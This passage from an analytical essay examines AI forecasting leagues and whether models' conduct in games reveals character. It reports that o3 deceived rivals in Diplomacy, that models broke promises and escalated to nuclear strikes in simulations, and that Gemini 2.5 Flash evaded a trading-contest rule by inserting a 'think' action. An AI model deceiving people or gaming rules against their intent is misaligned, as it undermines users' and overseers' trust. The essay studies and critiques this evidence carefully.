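The best individual humans are also still ahead. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals scored higher than all 274 bots. With that many bots, a few would probably finish near the top by luck, which makes the professionals' result more impressive. But the conditions differed. In the spring, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could use the newest information.

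This near-parity applies to specialised systems. The best of Metaculus's own single-prompt bots in the spring used GPT-5.1 and finished 18th of 173, behind bots whose developers had built their own harnesses. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are about six months behind specialised systems.

Even 297 questions were too few to rank the leading models. Against the other Metaculus bots, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9, with overlapping intervals of 7.2 to 15.5 and 6.4 to 11.5. The effect of longer reasoning was easier to see. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting scored better in all eight comparisons. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen once in 256 attempts. Because all the pairs answered the same questions,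 the true odds are somewhat less extreme.

The Metaculus Cup, where humans and bots compete as individuals, gets more publicity but has only about fifty questions. A bot from the startup Preseen came third in the spring cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but still compared such results to exhibition matches. That caution seems right, because another Preseen bot from the spring's top ten had dropped to 40th partway through the summer.

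### ForecastBench and its two-year-old humans

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is much larger. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction sites such as Polymarket, and a program generates the rest from databases of data such as share prices and economic statistics. ForecastBench compares the models with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

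In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best system, from the startup Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would appear 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027, so the systems reached it slightly earlier than projected.

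The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The newest systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust both sets of scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human ability measured at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute itself warned that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

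The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 39 superforecasters and only 57 resolved questions from prediction sites. For each of those questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 on average, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on its own questions, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The intervals overlap almost completely, so it's unclear whether the superforecasters or Cassi's system is better.

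The results from Metaculus and ForecastBench suggest that the best AI systems are probably now close to the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Alexander goes further and writes that they "equal or beat" top humans. That may be true, but neither league's results can rule out a modest human lead.

### How the choice of questions changes the ranking

The same forecasters can appear ahead or behind depending on which questions count. In April 2026, people cited a ForecastBench table as evidence that language models had reached parity with superforecasters, but the table covered only the database questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that superforecasters still led by 80.3 to 75.8 on the questions from prediction sites. Language models have an advantage on database questions because they can quickly look up a long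 series and calculate how often it has risen or fallen.

By August the superforecasters' score on the market questions had dropped to 75.6, below the 76.6 of Cassi's system, even though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the drop to the published index, which depends on how difficult the whole pool of questions is. As harder questions came in, the same human forecasts received a lower score, so the difference between the April and August figures doesn't reflect a decline in the superforecasters' performance.

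Metaculus results also depend on question type. In the spring, its bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple choice. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the differences could easily be luck. If they are real, a league with more numeric questions would have put the bots ahead.

### Copying the market price

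On ForecastBench, the prompt for a market question normally includes a recent price. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, that price implies a probability of about 36%. A model could get a good score just by repeating that number.

ForecastBench runs its own simple models both with and without the price. Dominus compared the two versions on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price exactly would have scored about 70.9, so the models did slightly worse by departing from it.

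Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. An entry could have copied the price in its prompt exactly and still come out slightly behind, so it is inaccurate to say, as Dominus does, that the entries lost to the price they were handed.

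Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters have a lead over the market that would be significant in a single test. Dominus argues that each can fairly be tested on its own because other people had named both before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the beginning, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had named because it was already at the top of the table.

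Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that ordinary models added almost nothing to the market price over 25 ForecastBench rounds, and that this did not improve with scale. Superforecasters added much more in the one round where their forecasts were available. Vaticinus is a company in this field, but its finding agrees with what Dominus found for the simple models.

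A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the model copied it. A good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, and superforecasters also saw the prices and used them in their explanations. A model that repeats the price can be useful to someone who just wants a sensible probability, but it would be much less useful for a question with no market, such as whether a company's own project will finish on time.

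### FutureX, Prophet Arena and the effect of search

FutureX, another league, tests agents that look up information before they predict. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice* lists five harnesses built on the same model, GPT-5.4, with overall scores from 45.3 to 60.9 (higher is better). A table that listed only models wouldn't show that difference. The list covers one week and has no margins of error, so it is weak evidence about any particular harness. These five scores also don't show how the systems compare with people.

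Prophet Arena, from researchers at the University of Chicago, tries to reduce the effect of search by giving every model the same news and market prices. It reports both Brier scores and the returns from betting on the forecasts. Its main comparison is with the market, so it is a better test of whether models add information to the market price than of whether they match professional forecasters.

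Metaculus tested the effect of search more directly, with eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search set-ups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.5 points (interval −2.0 to 9.0). AskNews, the service most Metaculus bots use, averaged 3.2 and clearly beat only three of the others. So the choice between two good search services may not matter much, but a poor one can lower a model's score. Web access can also give a model live market prices even if the organiser left them out of the prompt.

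### How many questions does an edge take?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed Foresight Arena, a league that scores agents by how far their Brier score beats that of the market price on Polymarket. They also calculated how many questions it takes to detect such an edge. If the market gives an event probability *b* and the agent gives it *p*, the agent's edge on that question differs by 2|*b* − *p*| depending on whether the event happens. For an event with an even chance, the standard deviation is half that, or |*b* − *p*|.

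They assume that an agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points. The standard error after *n* unrelated questions is then 0.15/√*n*. Their test looks only for agents that are better than the market, and having an 80% chance of detecting an edge requires it to be about 2.49 standard errors. For an edge of 0.02, this gives

*n* = (2.49 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 350,

or 50 rounds of seven questions. Under the stricter two-sided standard used earlier for chess, it would take about 440 questions. Halving the edge to 0.01 raises the original figure to about 1,400 questions, or 200 rounds.

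An edge of 0.02 is not particularly small. An agent whose probabilities differed from the market's by 15 points and were always exactly right would have an expected edge of 0.15², or 0.0225. Most real agents will be wrong in some of their disagreements with the market, so their edge will be smaller and harder to detect.

The paper also has a leaderboard with Claude Opus 4.5 first and GPT-5.2 second, but these results come from a simulation. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain in the results section that the names are placeholders for made-up agents, so the table is not evidence about those models. Their introduction, however, calls the same results a "50-round live evaluation".

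### When questions or forecasters are related

All these calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. Suppose a league asks about the price of oil, petrol prices, inflation and interest rates in the same month. One surprise in the oil market could decide all four. If the scores on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

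independent questions. With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. Metaculus gives related questions less weight in its bot rankings, though every question counts fully in the comparison with the professionals. ForecastBench asks for up to eight forecasts on a single database question, so the 521 resolved database results for the superforecasters probably contain far less information than their number suggests.

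The same formula applies to forecasters who tend to make the same mistakes. Bencsik and colleagues cite a finding that ten agents built on one model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, which is separate from their own estimate of 1.2 for agents trading in the same market. The cited finding comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The questions had known answers and did not involve future events.

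The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) is about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the formula can't exceed 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. In the experiment, markets of 5 to 40 copies were right between 66% and 70% of the time, about as often as a single copy. The gap between ten copies (67.6%) and one (70.2%) is well within the margin of error, although the researchers conclude that ten did worse.

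Some of this correlation would exist in any group, since people also tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that a test built around misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, but they show that training contributes to it. They compared copies of one model saved before and after it learned from human-style preferences between answers, and the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Between different model families it averaged 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. The exact figure of 1.4 therefore shouldn't be applied to current models predicting elections, but their errors are very likely correlated too.

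Bots in a prediction league may share a model, so their scores are not fully independent evidence. Of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4. Their results partly measure the same model, and if it misjudges an event, most of their bots may be wrong together. Metaculus also tested teams of bots, whose forecasts are combined into one. The spring's top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Weak entrants probably explain most of the decline in larger teams, since the combined forecast counts them equally with the best bots.

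### Intelligent Alpha's 68%

Some forecasting tests report how often a model was right instead of scoring its probabilities. In one of them, Intelligent Alpha's earnings test, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time. According to ThinkAdvisor, the models had company filings, analysts' forecasts and transcripts of earnings calls, and could run up to ten web searches.

Whether 68% is good depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the more common answer is correct. The result was reported without one. In a typical quarter, about 75% of S&P 500 companies earn more than analysts forecast. If the task was to predict whether a company would beat analysts' forecasts, someone who always answered yes could well have done better than ChatGPT. If the task was to predict whether analysts would raise or lower their forecasts, the base rate may be closer to 50%, and 68% would be a good result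 over enough companies.

The 68% probably also includes some luck, because it is the best result of ten models over several quarters. Intelligent Alpha runs a fund that relies on language models, so it benefits commercially when they look good at this task. The result would be much more informative if the company published the number of companies covered, the base rate and the scores of all ten models.

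## Does a model's conduct in a game reveal its character?

Prediction leagues measure how accurate models are, but many people watch contests to find out what the models are like, such as whether they keep their word, hold grudges or start wars. This was partly why Every launched AI Diplomacy in June 2025. On the project's website, the company asked whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word while competing or lie to get ahead.

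Eighteen models took part, with seven in each game. DeepSeek's R1 wrote to an opponent, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over winning. OpenAI's o3 did best, by scheming and deceiving its rivals.

These portraits came from 15 games, with seven seats in each. If the 18 models had shared those 105 seats equally, each would have played about six times. The seven countries have different neighbours, and Russia starts with an extra unit. With so few games, a model's apparent temperament could depend a lot on which country it played and who its neighbours were.

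### Diplomacy under controlled conditions

A later peer-reviewed paper on the same project, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), removed much of this variation by having each model play 20 games, always as France and against six copies of a small model called Devstral Small. Results still varied so much that the models' confidence intervals overlapped.

The paper describes o3 differently. It was one of the two strongest models, along with Kimi K2, but it stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army. In games without messages, where nobody can lie, o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2, so it doesn't need deception to do well, at least against weak opponents.

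They ran these games because they suspected that o3's good relationships were holding it back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. o3 did lead Kimi K2 by more without messages (3.1 points) than with negotiation (0.65 points). But the p-values imply that the difference between the two leads has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could easily be chance.

Changing the prompt changed how the models behaved. With the original instructions, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. After three rewrites, the last of which included the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards", the share fell to 24.1%. Devstral Small, playing France, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10, a change that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Someone who had seen only the early games would have called Mistral Small cautious.

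The choice of opponents mattered too. Kimi K2's messages were aggressive when it faced weak models and restrained when it faced stronger ones.

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models broke their promises, using eight games per model. GPT-4o picked out the promises in each model's messages and judged whether its next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, 35%, and Kimi K2 the most, 51%. The rates depend heavily on the kind of promise:

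| Promise | Broken by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Broken by Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 49.3% |
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 29.9% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| To support another player's unit | 65.8% | 71.8% |

The researchers think that models make promises that are easy to keep and break the ones that would limit their freedom most. Mistakes in giving orders could also explain this pattern. Keeping a promise of support requires giving exactly the right order at the right moment, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. A failure to act counted as a broken promise.

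The first two rows are better evidence about honesty because it is harder to attack someone by accident, and the two models also differ most there. Kimi K2 made more promises to join attacks, a kind of promise every model often broke, but with Gemini's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48% of them. This is some evidence of a difference in disposition, although it comes from eight games per model and a single judge.

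### "Machiavellian" Gemini

Some of the best-known labels come from a much simpler game, the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played this game repeatedly against one another and against simple programs. The models made almost 32,000 decisions. The researchers called Gemini "Machiavellian" and OpenAI's models "trusting". After each round, the match ended with a fixed probability, which the prompt stated. This is how often the models cooperated:

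| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player always present | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| With Claude, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

For the newer models, the dramatic contrast comes from the 75% tournament alone, and there defecting was simply the right way to play. Let δ be the probability that a match continues after each round. Suppose the opponent cooperates until somebody betrays it and then defects forever. Ignoring the tournament's 30-round cap, constant cooperation earns an average of

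3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ),

while constant defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays only if δ is at least one half. With a 25% chance of ending, it earns 12 points against 8 for defection. With a 75% chance, it earns 4 against 5.33.

The prompt told the models to maximise their total score, so Gemini was following its instructions. GPT-4o mini's steady cooperation could reflect a trusting disposition, or it could be a mistake. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end, then chose to cooperate to build trust.

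Each tournament ran only once, and the models were small even by the standards of 2025. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* nevertheless applied those labels to the Gemini and ChatGPT brands. It also reported that OpenAI's models paid less attention to the remaining time as the end became more likely. The last step in that trend is based on ten sampled explanations, three of which mentioned time.

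Some differences recurred. The OpenAI model cooperated more than Gemini in all seven tournaments. If the two had the same tendency to cooperate and the tournaments were independent, the chance of the same one cooperating more every time would be 1 in 64. Among the newer models, Gemini cooperated in the round after a betrayal 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the tournament, and GPT-4o mini 15% to 47%. So Gemini was consistently less forgiving in this game, but the size of the difference depended on the conditions.

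### Payne's nuclear crises

The most alarming descriptions of models' character appeared in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February 2026. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

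In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". Payne called Claude a "calculating hawk", Gemini "the madman" and GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde", because GPT-5.2 behaved so differently when a game had a deadline. Their records against each other, in wins and losses:

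| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

With numbers this small, a split as uneven as GPT-5.2's would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference, and so would one as uneven as Claude's. The choice of actions is stronger evidence. On Payne's scale, which goes up to 1,000, the median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

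Payne sees "striking parallels" between the models' personalities in the nuclear game and those in the prisoner's dilemma study. Gemini does look aggressive in both, but the other comparisons are less convincing. When the end was near, GPT-4o mini became more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the nuclear game. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the prisoner's dilemma study, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the hawk in the nuclear game. These are different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but treating "Claude" or "GPT" as one character would be a mistake.

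Claude Sonnet 4 also played in AI Diplomacy, where Every concluded that the Claude models often chose peace over victory. This suggests that at least part of the difference came from the games.

### How the rules encouraged escalation

In Payne's simulation, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Conceding therefore normally lost territory, so the fact that the models made no concessions shows little about whether they would in a game that rewarded compromise. Claude's record in games without deadlines may partly show that it worked out how to win.

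The simulation also included accidents. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. The reply also objects that Payne's chart of the models' actions includes the accidental ones. Payne discloses both accidents but at one point still describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to reach the maximum.

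The models were also playing characters. The prompt described one leader as cautious and intellectual, and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado". Payne quotes Gemini describing its "intuitive with bravado" style as evidence that it used unpredictability as a strategy, but Gemini was repeating its character description. Another quotation in the same passage comes from a game that Claude played against itself, according to Payne's footnote.

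Payne has a good answer to part of this criticism. Each model played both leaders, and the differences between models persisted in both roles. All three models had the same rules and character descriptions, so those can't fully explain why the models acted differently, though they could explain why all three escalated so much. The study is therefore better evidence that the models differ than that any of them is warlike.

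*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation for why all the models escalated, which Panda and Reddie consider plausible but unproven. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

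### Asking the same question five times

A much larger study found less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. They changed the countries and added sentences to turn these scenarios into 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order.

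In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in up to 22% of answers.

Some of the difference from Payne's 95% arises because that figure counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest must come from the models, the rules and the situations, since Payne's models had to win a crisis that got worse over many turns, while those in the larger study answered a single question.

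Jensen and colleagues attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists through changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as asking again or reordering the options. But models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the highest rates of nuclear answers, but calling it a hawk would hide its inconsistency, since 78% of those answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones.

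A model's stable tendency in one area may also not extend to a closely related one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) and also the most likely to recommend a nuclear strike (1.9%).

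### When a sentence changes the outcome

Other experiments show how far a small change to a game can shift behavior. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on simulated conflicts between states run by four models. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When the models learned that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Letting them communicate reduced the share of games ending in war to 42.5%.

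Anthropic's Sonnet model changed the most, from no wars in the basic version to war in every game with a known ending. This is logical because nobody can retaliate after the last period, so attacking then is safe. A player who expects an attack in period ten then has less reason to hold back in period nine, and so on back to the start. GPT-5 had the highest rate of war of the four models, at 96.3% of its games across all versions. Payne, however, found the closely related GPT-5.2 almost passive when there was no deadline.

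*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and much less when it stressed law and self-determination. The models may still differ from one another under the same prompt, but a claim that a model escalates is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), as summarised by Jensen and colleagues, reports that having to reason in Japanese instead of English makes some models much less likely to advise a nuclear strike. This would be surprising if those models had a fixed attitude to nuclear war.

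### Lying when the rules allow it

Deception in these games is even harder to interpret than aggression, because Diplomacy allows players to lie and Werewolf requires some of them to. If an organiser asks a model to win such a game, lying may be part of doing the job well. Just as people who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers, a model that lies in a game won't necessarily deceive its users.

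Kaggle's Werewolf ratings are based on tens of thousands of games but still reveal little about honesty. A high rating reflects skill at both lying and catching liars, since models play on both sides. It doesn't show whether a model would lie if it had a choice. Lies that don't help the model's side would be more informative, because the rules don't explain them.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a game. Nobody gets hurt in a simulated war, so a model that orders a nuclear strike in one may be treating it as fiction. Or it might order the strike in a real crisis too. A contest alone can't show which explanation is right, because the moves in the game would look the same either way.

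### Trading styles that lasted

The best argument for taking conduct in contests seriously is that some patterns recur. Nof1 found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often sold short (bet that a price would fall) in both the trial runs and the live season of Alpha Arena, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did. In both, Qwen 3 also took large positions and GPT-5 stated low confidence. Nof1 saw similar differences between models in a later season, although the first season's profits did not repeat.

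A model's style can be steadier than its profit, for the same reason as in poker. A few price movements can determine its final balance for the season, but it makes many decisions about direction, size and confidence, so a consistent habit shows up much sooner than skill does.

Some habits did not last. Qwen, for example, traded rarely in the first season but very often in one account of the next. Nof1 also designed all the prompts and harnesses, so the recurring differences may depend partly on how it presented the market. A model that prefers large positions in Alpha Arena might not be reckless with a company's budget.

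Nof1 also reported one case of a model that obeyed the letter of a rule but not its intent. In a trial version, models could not choose "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a neutral "think" action, which reset the count, and then went on holding. Like GPT-6 Astra's copying of a rival program in StarSkirmish, this is a warning that a model may look for a way around a rule, but one case can't show how often it does so. The model may have understood the purpose of the limit and evaded it, or it may have taken "think" to be an acceptable way of complying. Nof1 could have investigated which explanation was right by explaining the rule's purpose and rerunning the same situation many times.

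### What a claim about disposition needs

To claim that a model is deceptive, trusting or reckless, researchers first need to see how it behaves over repeated runs. Running whole games many times is expensive, so Duffy and colleagues save a game at an important moment and replay only that phase, up to 120 times for less than $10. In one experiment, every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to win them over by a set method, such as lying or apologising. Because the model was told which method to use, the results show which methods work, not which one a model prefers. Replaying the same position without those instructions would show how often each model chooses to lie.

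The pattern also has to hold when the framing changes. A tester could remove the instruction to win, describe the situation as a business negotiation, or state that honesty matters more than the result. If a model stops lying as soon as the prompt says that lying is unwelcome, the original result shows that it follows the rules of the game. Continued lying would be much more worrying. Some dispositions may depend on conditions, such as a tendency to take bigger risks near a deadline. These are still useful to know about if the conditions have the same effect in other tasks.

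Finally, a claim about a model's character should predict its behavior outside the game. In Diplomacy, Kimi K2 broke promises not to attack far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. If that reflects a general disposition, Kimi K2 should also break more promises when both models negotiate with suppliers for a company, under a prompt that doesn't mention winning. A researcher could write down that prediction, run the negotiation a few hundred times with each model, and count the broken promises. If Kimi K2 broke no more than Gemini, the difference in Diplomacy would only show how the two models play that game.

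## How do contests change what the public and buyers believe?

Alpha Arena's first two rounds drew more than 50 million views on social media, according to a May 2026 press release from SUI Group, an investor in Nof1. Probably only a small share of those viewers read Nof1's long post about the contest's flaws. The rest formed their opinion from a chart, a headline or someone's comment.

### Verdicts on an unfinished season

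The season ended on 3 November 2025, but news sites began to declare winners a week earlier. On 27 October, ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek had gained 120% in nine days. A day later, Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek and Qwen AI Beat US Rivals In Crypto Trading Contest* reported DeepSeek at $22,900 and Qwen up 108%. DeepSeek finished with $10,489. It and Qwen were the only models that made a profit over the whole season, but someone who copied DeepSeek's positions from that $22,900 peak until the end would have lost about 54%, and copying Qwen's over the same period would have lost about 41%.

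Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* used the line "Western Models Lose 80% Capital in One Week". But the same article reported that Grok 4 was down only about 20%, and Slashdot reported that GPT-5, the worst of the six models, had lost nearly 60%. Bitcoin Magazine also praised the Western models' "eastern open source counterparts", although Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen3-Max, one of those counterparts.

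A live table makes such headlines more likely because it gives reporters many chances to see a model at its peak. Suppose an unskilled trader has a 10% chance of finishing the season above some impressive balance. If its account rises and falls at random, it has about a 20% chance of reaching that balance at some point, because from there it is equally likely to finish above or below. With six such traders acting independently, the chance that at least one reaches that balance during the season is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, while the chance that at least one finishes above it is 47%.

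After the season, Jiemian reported Qwen's win and the American losses without mentioning luck. Malik (2025), in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models Including GPT-5*, repeated Nof1's warning about luck and disclosed that Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, the source of the figures. Malik still concluded that the results reinforced the view that Chinese systems were starting to rival and sometimes surpass Western ones.

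The results only weakly supported that view. If luck alone had decided the order, the two Chinese models would have taken the top two places one time in 15. Reporters would presumably also have noticed if those models had taken the bottom two, so the chance of a striking national pattern would have been two in 15. The pattern also didn't last, since an American model did best in Season 1.5.

In January 2026, a pro-Grok account called X Freeze posted that the mystery model in Season 1.5 had been Grok 4.20 and that it was the only model to make a profit. *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* (Gairola, 2026), a news story based on the post, called the result "an early win for real-world AI monetization". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, joked that it might pay for the company's GPUs, the chips that run its models. Grok 4.20's four accounts had made a combined profit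 of between $4,000 and $5,000.

Six of the 32 accounts finished in profit, and Grok 4.20 had only four accounts, so at least two profitable accounts belonged to other models. The claim that only Grok made money may still be true if each model's results are added up across the four modes.

Musk had been more dismissive about chess. Before Grok 4 lost the final of Kaggle's exhibition, the BBC quoted him as saying that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess". Companies that promote their wins and play down their other results are selecting results in the same way as people who post only striking screenshots.

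The organisers were generally more careful than the coverage. Nof1 had said that a single run couldn't identify a permanent best trader, and Google had called its chess knockout an exhibition. Ross, who found no evidence of trading skill in Alpha Arena, still credited the organisers with being open about this. But Nof1 also published a live table that ranked the models to the dollar without showing how little the order meant. Nof1 could have shown a range of results from random traders next to the models' balances.

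A headline can also mislead through its choice of comparison. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Beats OpenAI, Google in AI Coding Rank* describes a fourth-place finish. Qwen3.7-Max ranked above the models from OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic's Claude models held the other four places in the top five. According to the article, Alibaba had not overtaken OpenAI or Google in AI overall.

### Betting on the leaderboard

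People also bet on Alpha Arena. Ross reports that Polymarket took bets on the biggest winner, the biggest loser and whether any model would reach $50,000. Accrue's *Alpha Arena AI trading competition winner?* lists $1.0 million in trades on the first season's winner, about 17 times the $60,000 the models started with. Trading volume counts the same money every time a bet changes hands, so much less was at risk at any moment.

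The bets were on which model would have the highest balance at the deadline, not on which was most skilled. A tie would go to the model with the higher win rate, then to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. A high price for Qwen meant that bettors expected it to be ahead on 3 November. Even someone who thought Qwen had no skill could sensibly bet on it if it already had a big lead.

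Ross placed one of these bets. On 31 October, the market gave Grok a 1% chance of being the biggest loser, while Ross's simple forecast gave it 9%. Ross bet a dollar and lost. At those odds, one lost bet shows almost nothing about which estimate was better.

Betting continued in Season 1.5, in a market that Orrery traces to Polymarket. Struct, a site that tracks such markets, shows 199 traders and $31,000 in trades on one possible winner. It also lists $2.03 million in trades in a separate market on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026.

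A bet on which model is "best" needs an agreed way to pick the winner, and a public ranking is a convenient one. In January 2025, Mousterou noted that Polymarket was using Chatbot Arena, the crowd-voted ranking that later became LMArena, to decide which company had the top model. Anyone who bets on a crowd vote has a reason to try to influence it.

### Why a short record is convincing

People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the whole. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 84 fellow researchers at psychologists' meetings. They asked them to imagine an experiment on 20 subjects with a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero, and to estimate how likely a new group of ten subjects was to also give a significant result under a slightly easier test.

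The median answer was 85%, and only nine of the 84 answered between 40% and 60%. A reasonable estimate is about 48%, because with half as many subjects, an effect of the same size would on average be 2.23/√2, or 1.58, standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.64 that the easier test required. If researchers with statistical training make this mistake, readers of a trading table probably do too.

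Readers can correct for it if they know how reliable the contest is. On average, a model's advantage in a repeat of the contest will be

expected advantage = reliability × observed advantage.

Qwen's 22% gain in Season 1 was about 50 percentage points better than the average of the six models. Nobody has measured the reliability of a 17-day trading season, but if it were 0.1, Qwen's expected lead over the average in a repeat season would be only about five points.

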